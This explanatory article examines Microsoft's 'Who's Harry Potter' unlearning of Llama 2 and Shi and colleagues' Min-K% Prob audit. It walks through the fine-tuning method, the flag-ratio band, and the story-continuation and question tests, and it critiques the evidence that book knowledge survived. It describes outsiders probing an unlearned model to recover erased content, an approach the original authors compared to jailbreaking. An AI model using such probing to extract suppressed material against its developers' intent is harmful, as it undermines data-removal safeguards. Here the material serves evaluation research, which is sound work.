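# The Min-K% Prob Audit of the "Who's Harry Potter" Unlearned Model

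## What was the "Who's Harry Potter" model, and what was it said to have forgotten?

Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter is a language model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft released in October 2023. They altered Meta's chat model Llama-2-7b-chat (the original model) to respond as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. Their version (the unlearned model) was an early test of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Weijia Shi and colleagues later audited the unlearned model using a detection score called Min-K% Prob and reported that it could still produce content related to the novels.

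### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and pretraining on 2 trillion tokens of text. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

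The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of 90%, and the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and the log-probability falls as the token becomes less likely, to about −0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.01.

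Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The loss is the error that this process reduces. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller, selected set of text. Meta used fine-tuning in turning the pretrained Llama 2 into a chat model.

### Why not simply retrain?

Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Approximate unlearning means changing the trained model, with less computation, so that it behaves as if it had been retrained that way. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define both formally. Because training involves chance, a given dataset leads to a distribution of possible models rather than a single one. An exact method yields the same distribution as retraining on the remaining data, while an approximate method must bring the distance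 between the two distributions below a stated tolerance. Researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on the model's behaviour, but either way they compare against a reference model, which is trained without the data.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) compare about one GPU-hour (an hour of work by one graphics processor) of fine-tuning with the 184,320 GPU-hours that Touvron and colleagues report for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Elsewhere they put the fine-tuning at roughly 30 minutes on four processors, or two GPU-hours, and their method also needs an auxiliary model with its own training, but the total is still far less than pretraining required.

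Besides cost, another obstacle was that Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Meta's training data. The data did include Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books with the Harry Potter series among them, but in an article that accompanied the paper, they could only cite "several sources" for this. They therefore had no Llama model trained without the books to compare with their own. They also taught the books to Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, and then applied their method to it. Phi-1.5 before this training would have made a natural reference model, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. It reports only that the results were qualitatively very similar to those for Llama.

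The missing comparison matters because a reference model, retrained without the deleted text, may still predict some of that text correctly from what it learned elsewhere, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Successful unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the deleted text.

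### How the method works

Eldan and Russinovich found little promise in the obvious way to make a model forget a text, which is to reverse the training loss so that a correct prediction of the next word counts as an error. Two of their examples show why. In one, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". Penalizing that prediction would mostly damage the model's handling of the ordinary phrase "my name is". In the other, the text is "Harry Potter's two best friends are", and the original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione" as the next word. Reversed training would lower the probability of "Ron" slowly, because the size of the correction to a token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and this is smallest for the tokens the model predicts most strongly. Once "Ron" had dropped, "Hermione" would be the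 most likely token.

So the model needs a plausible alternative to "Ron". Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction, meaning the token that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They estimate it in two ways and combine the results.

One route begins by training the original model further on the books. The resulting "reinforced" model drifts towards Harry Potter even when the prompt gives no hint of him, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose logits rise during this extra training are probably tied to the books, and a formula marks them down:

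v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and the baseline is the original model. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula penalises only tokens whose logits have risen above the baseline. The constant α, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5, controls the strength of the penalty.

Some invented numbers show the effect on the sentence about the two best friends. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 12, "Hermione" 11 and the word "a" 7, and the reinforced model gives them 14, 13 and 6. "Ron" falls to 12 − 5 × 2 = 2 and "Hermione" to 1, while "a" stays at 7 and becomes the top choice. But the reinforced model may instead have learned that "Hermione" fits better at this point in the story. If it gives "Ron" 11.5 and "Hermione" 14, the formula leaves "Ron" at 12, still the top choice.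 The formula also does little where the original model already gives the book's word a very high probability, because further training then hardly changes anything.

To handle these cases, Eldan and Russinovich built a dictionary. They gave random passages to GPT-4, OpenAI's model, and had it list expressions specific to the books, with a neutral substitute for each. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Ron" became "Tom" and "Harry" became "Jon". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted for the altered version.

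With both parts in place, the example runs as follows.

1. The sentence becomes something like "Jon's two best friends are", and the original model's predictions for it spread over ordinary names and phrases.
2. These logits take the place of v_baseline in the formula. The reinforced model processes the unaltered sentence, where "Ron" and "Hermione" score very high, and the subtraction pushes both far down.
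3. The token with the highest remaining logit, perhaps "a", becomes the label.
4. Fine-tuning trains the original model to predict that label after the original words, "Harry Potter's two best friends are".

The last step matters most because it pairs the real name with a generic continuation, which weakens the link between Harry Potter and his friends. If the model had merely swapped "Harry" for "Jon", the same link would have remained under the new name. The released model continues the sentence with "a talking cat and a dragon".

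Applied to the line "Hi, my name is Harry", the substitution would teach the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To prevent this, Eldan and Russinovich excluded repeated appearances of a dictionary term within a block of text from the loss, and lowered the logits of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

These steps concentrate the change on names and coined terms. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes the method in the same way and notes that other concepts in the documents keep their names and so are not affected. If a passage of plain narration has no dictionary term in or before it, the substitution leaves it unaltered, and its labels are the original model's own predictions, minus whatever the reinforcement penalty removes. That penalty can affect any word, including those in ordinary prose. But if the original model could recite a descriptive sentence from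 the books, the method did comparatively little to remove that ability.

### What was the target?

For the unlearning procedure, Eldan and Russinovich used a training text that combined 2.1 million tokens of the books with 1 million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They wrote in their paper that they aimed to imitate a model retrained without the chosen text, and that any loss of what the model had learned from the Wikipedia article would be an unwanted side-effect. In the model card for the release, Microsoft made the broader claim that "(almost) all knowledge" of the series was gone, including what came from Wikipedia.

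Behaving like a model trained without the novels is a different standard from having no knowledge of the series, because a model trained on the rest of the internet would still name Ron and Hermione.

Later writers disagree on how to classify the method. Triantafillou and colleagues list it among attempts to remove the training influence of specific texts. Yoon and colleagues count it as knowledge editing, because it replaces the model's answers without removing the influence of the data. Yoon and colleagues' classification better fits how the method works, though its stated goal was to remove that influence.

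### The evidence for forgetting

Eldan and Russinovich measured success with two scores, both called Familiarity. For the completion score, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts based on randomly drawn passages of the books, each a fragment that a reader of the series could finish. GPT-4 then sorted the model's completions into four classes. A completion with names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only mentioned wizards or fantasy themes unprompted, while lucky guesses and unrelated answers scored zero. Because GPT-4 sorted inaccurately, Eldan and Russinovich also inspected the final completions by hand. For the probability score, they used 30 prompts and divided the possible next tokens into book-specific and generic ones. The score is the total probability of the book-specific tokens, averaged over the prompts.

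| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

Most of the drop came in the first 20 steps. Eldan and Russinovich do not state what they divided the completion score by. If the final 0.007 is an average over the 300 prompts, the total is 2 points; if they scaled the score so that the worst possible result is 1, the total is 10 or 11. In either case, at most two of the 300 completions can have contained something unique to the books. Scores on all seven general benchmarks fell by 0.006 to 0.026.

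Both the reinforced model and the dictionary seem to have been necessary. Using the reinforced model alone barely changed the Familiarity score, and prompts about Harry's best friends still produced the old answers. Using the dictionary alone could match the final Familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark scores more. HellaSwag, for instance, fell to 0.54.

The figures are strong evidence that the model had stopped producing Harry Potter material in reply to prompts of this kind. They are much weaker evidence that it had come to resemble a model retrained without the books, because nobody knows what such a model would have scored. Yoon and colleagues raise this objection to unlearning tests in general, since a model can fail to give the expected answer without matching a retrained model. In one example from the "Who's Harry Potter" paper, a prompt set in one of Harry's lessons breaks off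 at "he felt the scar on his", and the probability of the first token of "forehead" falls from almost 1 to 0.19 over the 120 steps. The remaining probability could be a trace of the books or what any model would predict about a scar.

### Leaks, warnings and an open invitation

Eldan and Russinovich reported some failures themselves. The unlearned model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to an invented "Harry Hex" series. It also gave the same answer as the original model, "Mudblood", when asked for the wizarding insult for people of non-magical parentage. Eldan and Russinovich called these leaks Wikipedia-level knowledge, which people can pick up without reading the books. They suspected that the leaks survived because their training text left out material beyond the novels, such as merchandise and the theme park. This explanation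 fits the two examples badly, because both words come from the novels and "Hogwarts" had its own entry in the dictionary.

Eldan and Russinovich also cautioned that the method might be harder to extend to other text, such as non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas. The unusual names in the Harry Potter books may have made them an easy case, and GPT-4's prior knowledge of the books may have helped in compiling the dictionary.

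They did not consider their own tests sufficient, so they put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where it remains as Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* under a research licence. They compared testing unlearning to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and asked outsiders to try to recover the erased knowledge. They suggested that studying token probabilities would reveal the model's "latent familiarity with unlearned content", which prompts and completions might miss. Min-K% Prob, the score that Shi and colleagues used in their audit, is calculated from those probabilities.

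## How was the audit carried out, and what did it find?

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) developed Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* to find out whether a model had been trained on a given text, at a time when developers had become reluctant to disclose their training data. They tried the score on three practical problems: detecting copyrighted books in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3, detecting test questions that had leaked into training data, and auditing the unlearned model.

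### Membership inference and AUC

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. A typical test computes a score for the text and classifies it as a member if the score passes a threshold.

Shi and colleagues describe their access to the model as "black box", but the test needs the probability of every token in the text, so someone who sees only a model's replies can't run it. Ke, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pretraining Data Detection for LLMs*, more accurately call this kind of access "gray-box". The auditors could get these probabilities because anyone could download both the original and the unlearned model.

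Pretraining text tends to be harder to detect than fine-tuning text, because the model usually sees each text once instead of several times. Many earlier tests also used a second model, trained on similar data, to account for some texts being easier to predict than others. Cost and undisclosed training data usually make this impractical for large language models. Min-K% Prob needs only the model being tested.

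Researchers usually grade such tests by their AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.72, the member would get the higher score in about 72 of 100 random pairs.

### How Min-K% Prob works

Min-K% Prob is based on the hypothesis that a text the model has never seen will probably contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a text from the training data will contain fewer of them, because training raised their probability. An average over the whole text can hide this difference, since many tokens are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the text. The score therefore leaves out the easy tokens.

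1. The model processes the text and gives each token a log-probability, based on the tokens before it.
2. The tester picks out the k% of tokens with the lowest values.
3. The average of those values is the score.

As a formula:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over only the selected tokens, and E is their number. The score is negative, and a value closer to zero counts as a sign that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a separate validation set, using one of the larger models in Meta's first Llama series. The best value was 20, which they used in all their experiments.

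The hypothesis describes a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. Zhang (2025) points out in *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* that unseen text can get a high likelihood because its wording is common or repetitive, while text from the training data can get a low one because it contains rare tokens.

### First results, from 2023

To test the score, Shi and colleagues needed texts they knew were in a model's training data (members) and texts they knew were not (non-members), so they built a benchmark called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. The non-members were 394 articles about events after January 1, 2023, which models trained earlier could not have seen. For the members, they drew 394 articles at random from event pages several years older, since many models are trained on Wikipedia. They left out pages with little running text,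 such as lists and timelines, and cut the articles to 32, 64, 128 and 256 words. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase the articles to see whether the test still worked when the wording changed.

The strongest competing method on average was perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is usually calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability over all tokens, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains.

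| AUC reported in 2023 | Min-K% Prob | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, average over five models | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Excerpts from books, GPT-3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Test questions planted in training data | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Shi and colleagues describe the WikiMIA result as a 7.4% improvement, which is the relative difference between 0.72 and 0.67. Another of their measures better shows how well the test works on a single text. At a threshold that wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members, Min-K% Prob correctly identifies 22% of members on average, compared with 19% for perplexity.

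The test on books is closer to the audit. The test's members came from 50 books that ChatGPT had evidently memorized, and its non-members from 50 books first published in 2023, with 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book. Several things could explain the higher AUC. Shi and colleagues found that detection is easier with longer texts and larger models, and memorized books should be easier to detect than ordinary training text. The audit also used passages of 512 words, but its two models have only 7 billion parameters each, the smallest size in the comparison of Llama models. Later methods have scored higher than Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA.

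### A different use of the score

In the audit, Shi and colleagues assumed that the original model had learned from the Harry Potter books. They used Min-K% Prob to look for places where the fine-tuning had changed little, rather than to classify passages as members or non-members. Their numbers appear only in the preprint. The conference version, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024), still mentions the audit in its abstract but lacks the section that describes it.

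Shi and colleagues computed each passage's score under both models and took the ratio. If the unlearning had worked, names and other terms from the books should have become much less likely, so the unlearned model's score should be well below the original's. They flagged a passage as a suspected failure if the ratio was between 1/1.15 (about 0.87) and 1.15. The order of division doesn't matter, because inverting the ratio swaps the two limits. They give no reason for choosing 1.15.

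An invented passage of ten tokens shows the calculation. With k = 20, the score is the average for the two least likely tokens.

| | Two lowest probabilities | Score | Ratio to original | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 and 0.002 | −5.41 | | |
| Unlearned model, small changes | 0.008 and 0.001 | −5.87 | 1.08 | yes |
| Unlearned model, name forgotten | 0.002 and 0.0001 | −7.71 | 1.43 | no |

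In the last row, one of the ten tokens is a character's name, to which the original model gave a probability of, say, 0.7. The unlearned model gives it 0.0001 and keeps the probabilities of the other nine tokens the same. The name replaces the token at 0.01 as one of the two least likely, which moves the score enough to take the passage out of the band.

A single name has much less effect in a passage of 512 words. Suppose the passage has 700 tokens, the score averages the 140 lowest log-probabilities, and the original model scores −5. To leave the band, the score must fall to −5.75, a total fall of 105 across the 140 tokens. If each forgotten name enters the set at −9 and displaces a token at −3, it lowers the total by 6, so moving the passage out of the band takes about 18 forgotten names. On these assumptions, the audit would still flag a passage in which the unlearned model had forgotten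 a dozen names.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how high the two scores are. A passage that scores −3 under both models has the same ratio of 1 as a passage that scores −6 under both, although under Min-K% Prob the first is much more likely to be memorized text. The flag therefore shows only that the score changed little between the models, and a separate test was needed to check whether the unlearned model could still produce the text that came next.

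### Which passages did the audit flag?

Shi and colleagues cut the text of the first four Harry Potter books into about 1,000 passages of 512 words each. The ratio flagged 188 of them. The researchers report that perplexity alone flagged none.

This apparently decisive advantage for Min-K% Prob depends on how the comparison was set up. Suppose the same 15% band was applied to raw perplexity. Because perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, a perplexity ratio of 1.15 corresponds to a difference of only 0.14 in average log-probability (the natural logarithm of 1.15). For Min-K% Prob, the band allows a 15% change in the average log-probability itself, so a score of −5 could fall by 0.75 and stay within the band.

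The gap between 0.14 and 0.75 overstates how much the two tests differ in strictness, because the two averages cover different tokens. If the least likely fifth of the tokens fell by 0.75 on average and the rest stayed the same, the average over the whole passage would fall by 0.15. That is close to the 0.14 limit for perplexity, so in this case the two tests are about equally strict.

Min-K% Prob and perplexity give different results when the other tokens change as well. Suppose the average log-probability of the least likely fifth falls by 0.5 and that of the remaining four-fifths by 0.1. The Min-K% Prob ratio is then 1.10, and the audit flags the passage. The average over all tokens has fallen by 0.18, so the perplexity ratio is 1.20 and perplexity doesn't flag it. Such small shifts are plausible after fine-tuning, particularly as the penalty in Eldan and Russinovich's method could affect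 any word. Perplexity may therefore have flagged nothing only because the band was too narrow for it.

Shi and colleagues don't state which band they used for perplexity, or whether they compared perplexities or their logarithms. With logarithms, the band would have been wider. For a passage with an average log-probability of −2, it would have allowed that average to change by 0.3. Settling this would require the code behind the comparison. A fairer test would have set the perplexity band so that it also flagged 188 passages, then checked which of the two sets the unlearned model completed better.

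### Completing the story

For each flagged passage, Shi and colleagues gave the unlearned model the first 200 words and had it write 20 continuations. They chose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the continuations differed. They then compared the continuations with the text of the book in two ways. SimCSE, a method that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, gave a similarity score between 0 and 1, and GPT-4 rated the similarity from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 5 (highly similar).

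Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to rate how closely the two texts matched in "content, context, and relevance", and to avoid a rating of 3 whenever possible. They counted ratings of 4 or more as close matches, so this instruction may have affected the count, because GPT-4 may have given a 2 or a 4 to continuations that deserved a 3.

The paper reports that ten passages had a rating of at least 4, which it calls "a considerable number", and that 5.3% of the continuations did too. Twenty continuations for each of 188 passages make 3,760, and 5.3% of that is about 200. If a passage counted as soon as one of its continuations reached 4, both statements could be true only if all 20 continuations did so for every one of the ten passages. That is very unlikely with random sampling. Ten passages out of 188 is also 5.3%, so the figure is probably the share of flagged passages, mislabelled as a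 share of continuations.

Shi and colleagues do not explain how they reduced the 20 ratings for each passage to one, so it is unclear how often the unlearned model came close to the books. If they took the highest rating, the result could come from as few as ten continuations out of 3,760, or about 0.3%. If they took the average, close matches must have been common for those ten passages.

The ten close matches that the audit found are about 1% of all the passages from the four books. The true number could be higher, because Shi and colleagues did not ask the model to continue the 800 or so unflagged passages. They also suggest that including the other three books might have exposed more failures. Without results for the unflagged passages, the story test can't show whether Min-K% Prob picked the right ones. The flags would be of no use if the model could continue the unflagged passages equally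 well.

Three of the close matches appear in the paper, with GPT-4 ratings of 5, 4 and 4 and SimCSE scores of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77. They come from the well-known scenes of Harry's underwater task in the fourth book, the troll in the first and the hippogriff lesson in the third.

### Answering questions

The second part of the audit does compare flagged with unflagged material. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, with answers, and applied the same band to the questions, which flagged 103 of them. Most of these questions are only a sentence long, so each score depends on a few tokens. For example, a question of 15 tokens has three in its lowest fifth, and a change in one of them can decide whether the audit flags the question.

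The researchers sampled 20 answers from the unlearned model to each flagged question and compared them with GPT-4's answers using ROUGE-L recall, the share of words in GPT-4's answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. The average was 0.23 for the flagged questions and 0.10 for the others, or about 0.11 over all 1,000.

These averages measure the share of words in GPT-4's reference answers that a model matches, not the share of questions it answers correctly. One reference answer is "The creature that guards the vaults at Gringotts Bank is a dragon." A model that replaced "dragon" with "troll" would match 11 of the 12 words and score 0.92 for a wrong answer. Another reference answer is the single word "Aragog", the name of a giant spider, so the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

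Still, the overlap was more than twice as high for the flagged questions, which is the audit's best evidence that the ratio is useful. The evidence would be stronger if Shi and colleagues had reported the length of the reference answers in each group, since longer answers that repeat the question could raise a group's score without reflecting more knowledge. They also give no scores for the original model, so the figures do not show how much the fine-tuning reduced its ability to answer the questions.

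Shi and colleagues list eight flagged questions that the unlearned model answered correctly, with a recall of 1, and they checked these answers against the books. The questions include which spell summons objects and what kind of animal Harry's pet Hedwig is. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the 103 flagged questions the model got right, or how many of its 20 attempts at each question succeeded.

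## Does the audit show that text from the books remained in the model?

A model can retain a book in several ways. It may reproduce the text word for word (verbatim memorization), or it may retain facts about the story, such as a character's name or what a spell does. It may also give the book's text unusually high probabilities, which reveal that the book was in its training data even if the model never copies a line. Shi and colleagues write in their introduction that the unlearned model could "still output related copyrighted content", which could mean copied text or only a similar story. Their published outputs show that the model could still state some facts about the series, but they contain no copied passage. The audit did not test whether the unlearned model's scores distinguished the Harry Potter books from books outside its training data.

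### The three published continuations

In all three story continuations that Shi and colleagues published, most of what matches the book was already in the prompt.

| Scene | Already in the prompt | In the book and the continuation only | Only in the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillyweed | Harry in a freezing lake, shivering, with gills | Webbed hands, flippers | Arms that turn into fins |
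| Troll | Harry and Ron hiding, a troll, grunting | The troll's skin, a thrown object, a slammed door | Red eyes, a library, "Mr. Hufflepuff" |
| Hippogriff | Hagrid and his dialect, politeness, approaching and touching the animal | Eye contact, a beak | A leash |

In the gillyweed scene, Harry has eaten a magical plant and grown gills, and the prompt breaks off at "the only thing that made". The continuation starts with "sense", which completes a stock phrase. Harry's hands then become webbed and his legs turn into flippers. In the book, his hands and feet become webbed, and his feet look like flippers. This is the closest match of the three. It could come from the novel or a web page about gillyweed, or it could be a reasonable guess, since webbed hands plausibly follow gills. GPT-4 gave this continuation a 5 despite noting that it left out Harry's exploration of the lake, about half of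 the book's passage.

The prompt for the second scene mentions the troll in its first line and ends with something huge and foul-smelling coming down the corridor, so a troll is the obvious next thing to write about. In the book, the boys lock the troll in a room, realise that Hermione is inside and go back to save her. None of these events appear in the continuation. Ron throws a book to distract the troll, and the boys hide behind a door. They are then trapped because "Mr. Hufflepuff" would never let them through the library. Hufflepuff is one of the four houses of Harry's school, and the prompt mentions "the Hufflepuffs" as a group. Using the name for a man suggests that the model had lost the name's meaning, unless the original model made mistakes like this too.

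In the prompt from the hippogriff lesson, Hagrid explains that Harry must bow and wait for the animal to bow back. In the book, Harry and the hippogriff then both bow. The continuation leaves out both bows and matches the book mainly in having someone keep his eyes on the animal's. The prompt also mentions tea leaves, in reference to a fortune-telling lesson, and the continuation has the character think about sharing his tea leaves with the hippogriffs.

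None of the continuations shares more than a few consecutive words with the book. The GPT-4 ratings and SimCSE scores don't measure copying, since a loose retelling can score well on either.

### The missing comparisons

A rating of 4 or 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what other models would have scored on the same prompts. Shi and colleagues published no continuations from the original model, although they had already used it to compute the flags. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the fine-tuning made close matches much rarer or had little effect on these passages.

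Continuations from a version of Llama 2 trained without the books would have shown how much of the similarity came from other sources, but nobody had one. As a rough substitute, the auditors could have given the unlearned model the first 200 words of passages from a novel published after its training ended and had GPT-4 rate the continuations in the same way. The model could not have memorized that novel, so any high ratings would have come from the prompts and general storytelling.

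The third missing comparison is with the unflagged passages. It matters because the audit can also flag plain narration that neither model memorized, and so had nothing to unlearn. Later tests of the same model and method supply some of the missing comparisons.

### How much text was there to forget?

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel they could extract from various models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from which Meta made the original model. They moved through the book ten characters at a time, taking 100 tokens at each step. They gave each model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. If that probability was at least 0.1%, they counted the second 50 tokens as extracted. The table gives the share of the book that falls within at least one extracted stretch.

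| Model | Share of the first book extracted |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.49% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.27% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 1.73% |

The novel has about 77,000 words, so 0.49% is fewer than 400 words. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, is a useful comparison because its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues think it learned its extractable passages from quotations elsewhere. Phi 4 is twice the size of Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2, but its higher figure shows that a model can learn this much of the text without training on the novel. For the second book, the figures are similar, at 0.23% for Llama 2 7B and 0.19% for Phi 4.

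These figures are lower bounds because Cooper and colleagues chose a strict threshold and longer prompts can extract more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when they lengthened the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens. But that model has ten times as many parameters as the original model, and smaller models generally memorize less. The researchers also tested the pretrained Llama 2 rather than the chat model.

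The original model could probably recite very little of the books, and it probably could never have recited most of the 188 flagged passages. The lack of copied text in the unlearned model's continuations is therefore weak evidence that the forgetting procedure worked.

The audit's sampling could also have missed memorized text. Cooper and colleagues would count a 50-token passage as memorized even if the model had only a 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly, which is about 87% per token. At that rate, a randomly sampled continuation usually departs from the book within the first ten tokens. Shi and colleagues had the token probabilities for every passage, so they could have calculated the chance of an exact copy directly.

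### The eight published answers

The eight answers to questions are better evidence that some knowledge survived. Five depend on specific facts about the series: the name of Hagrid's giant spider (Aragog), what kind of animal Hedwig is (an owl), what "Alohomora" does (unlock doors), and the spells for summoning objects ("Accio") and causing unbearable pain ("Crucio"). A model that knew nothing of Harry Potter would be very unlikely to produce "Aragog".

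The other three questions are weaker evidence. Two ask what guards treasure and what guards a bank's vaults, and the answer to both is a dragon, which usually guards treasure in fantasy stories. The third asks for the spell that conjures a flock of birds. The answer, "Avis", is Latin for "bird", so a model could get it by guessing that spells sound like Latin.

Three of the unlearned model's right answers give the wrong title. It places the bank's dragon in a "Harry Roper" series and the treasure dragon in the adventures of "Harry Rex". It correctly describes what "Alohomora" does but attributes it to a series called "Magic for Good". Eldan and Russinovich had seen the same kind of error when the model attributed Hogwarts to "Harry Hex". Their fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between these facts and the name Harry Potter while leaving some of the facts in place.

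The dragon questions also raise a doubt about the audit's best statistic, the higher average overlap with GPT-4's answers for flagged questions. A question with few special terms gives the fine-tuning little to change, so its score will probably stay nearly the same and the audit will probably flag it. Such a question may also be easier to answer from general knowledge. Some of the difference in overlap could therefore exist because flagged questions are more generic. A comparison with a reference model's answers would have shown how much.

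Even "Aragog" doesn't show that anything remained from the novels, because the name also appears in film credits, encyclopedias and fan sites. Shi and colleagues list a source in the novels for each answer, but the texts they give for Hedwig and for the bank's dragon are plot summaries in the present tense. Someone who had read only those summaries could answer both questions.

### Leo Osborne and the philosopher's stone

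The same problem affects attempts to prove from a model's probabilities that it was trained on a famous book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a thought experiment in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely to be drawn as "Harry Potter". A tester could measure how well the model predicts the real text, then replace every "Harry Potter" with "Leo Osborne" and measure again. Both versions were equally likely to be published, so if the model predicts the real one clearly better, it would seem to have been trained on the book.

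Suppose the developers removed every excerpt of the novels from the training data but kept Wikipedia. The model would still predict the real version better, because its training data would mention Harry Potter but not Leo Osborne. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the novels. To avoid this mistake, the tester would have to replace Harry with Leo in every article, review and fan page, account for the novels' effects on the rest of culture, and retrain the model on the result.

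Zhang and colleagues state the general difficulty in terms of the false positive rate, the chance that a test accuses a model that never trained on the text:

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is a model trained without x

Here x is the text, T is the tester's measurement (such as the model's average error on x), and S is the range of results that count as proof. The probability is taken over the models that training without x could have produced. Estimating it requires training such models, which nobody outside the company can do for a large commercial model.

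An audit that compares the unlearned model with the original can measure how much the model changed, but not how much it should have changed, because even without the books, the training data would have included the fan sites.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. Authors can hide a random string in a text before publishing it, then check how highly the model ranks it among the strings they could have chosen. If they picked it from 1,000 equally likely strings and the model ranks it in the top ten, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. Authors can also watermark the text by giving its wording a faint statistical pattern, then look for that pattern in a model's output. It is too late to use either method on the Harry Potter books. The third proof is to extract a long passage word for word, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Even this needs care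 with a widely quoted book, as Phi 4's results show. The audit's published outputs contain no long word-for-word passage from the books.

### How reliable is the score?

The dates of the WikiMIA articles may have helped Min-K% Prob reach its average AUC of 0.72. The member articles were several years older than the non-member articles, so a test could separate the two groups partly because a model assigns lower probabilities to text about events that happened after it was trained.

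*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested Min-K% Prob without this difference. Two of the method's creators, Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer, were co-authors. The study used Pythia, a family of models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The Pile's creators had set part of it aside as a test set, so members and non-members came from the same collection. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, close in size to the two models in the audit, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.516 over the whole Pile, barely better than chance. Its AUC was 0.512 on Wikipedia articles. The exception was code from GitHub, at 0.675. A stronger attack, which relies on a second model, reached only 0.549 over the whole Pile.

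Duan and colleagues blame the size of the training data, most of which a model sees only about once, and the many phrases that non-members share with it. They also found that changing a few words of a member often made these tests classify it as a non-member. This seems inconsistent with the WikiMIA results, where Min-K% Prob did almost as well on paraphrased articles (an average AUC of 0.71) as on the originals. If the score detected memory of the exact wording, paraphrasing should have lowered the AUC much more. Some of the method's success on WikiMIA therefore probably came from the difference in dates between members and non-members.

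The Harry Potter books may be easier to detect than the average document in the Pile, because so many websites quote them and repeated text is easier to detect. The date problem doesn't affect the audit directly, since the audit compares two models on the same text, but it weakens the assumption behind the flags that a high score is a good sign of memorized text.

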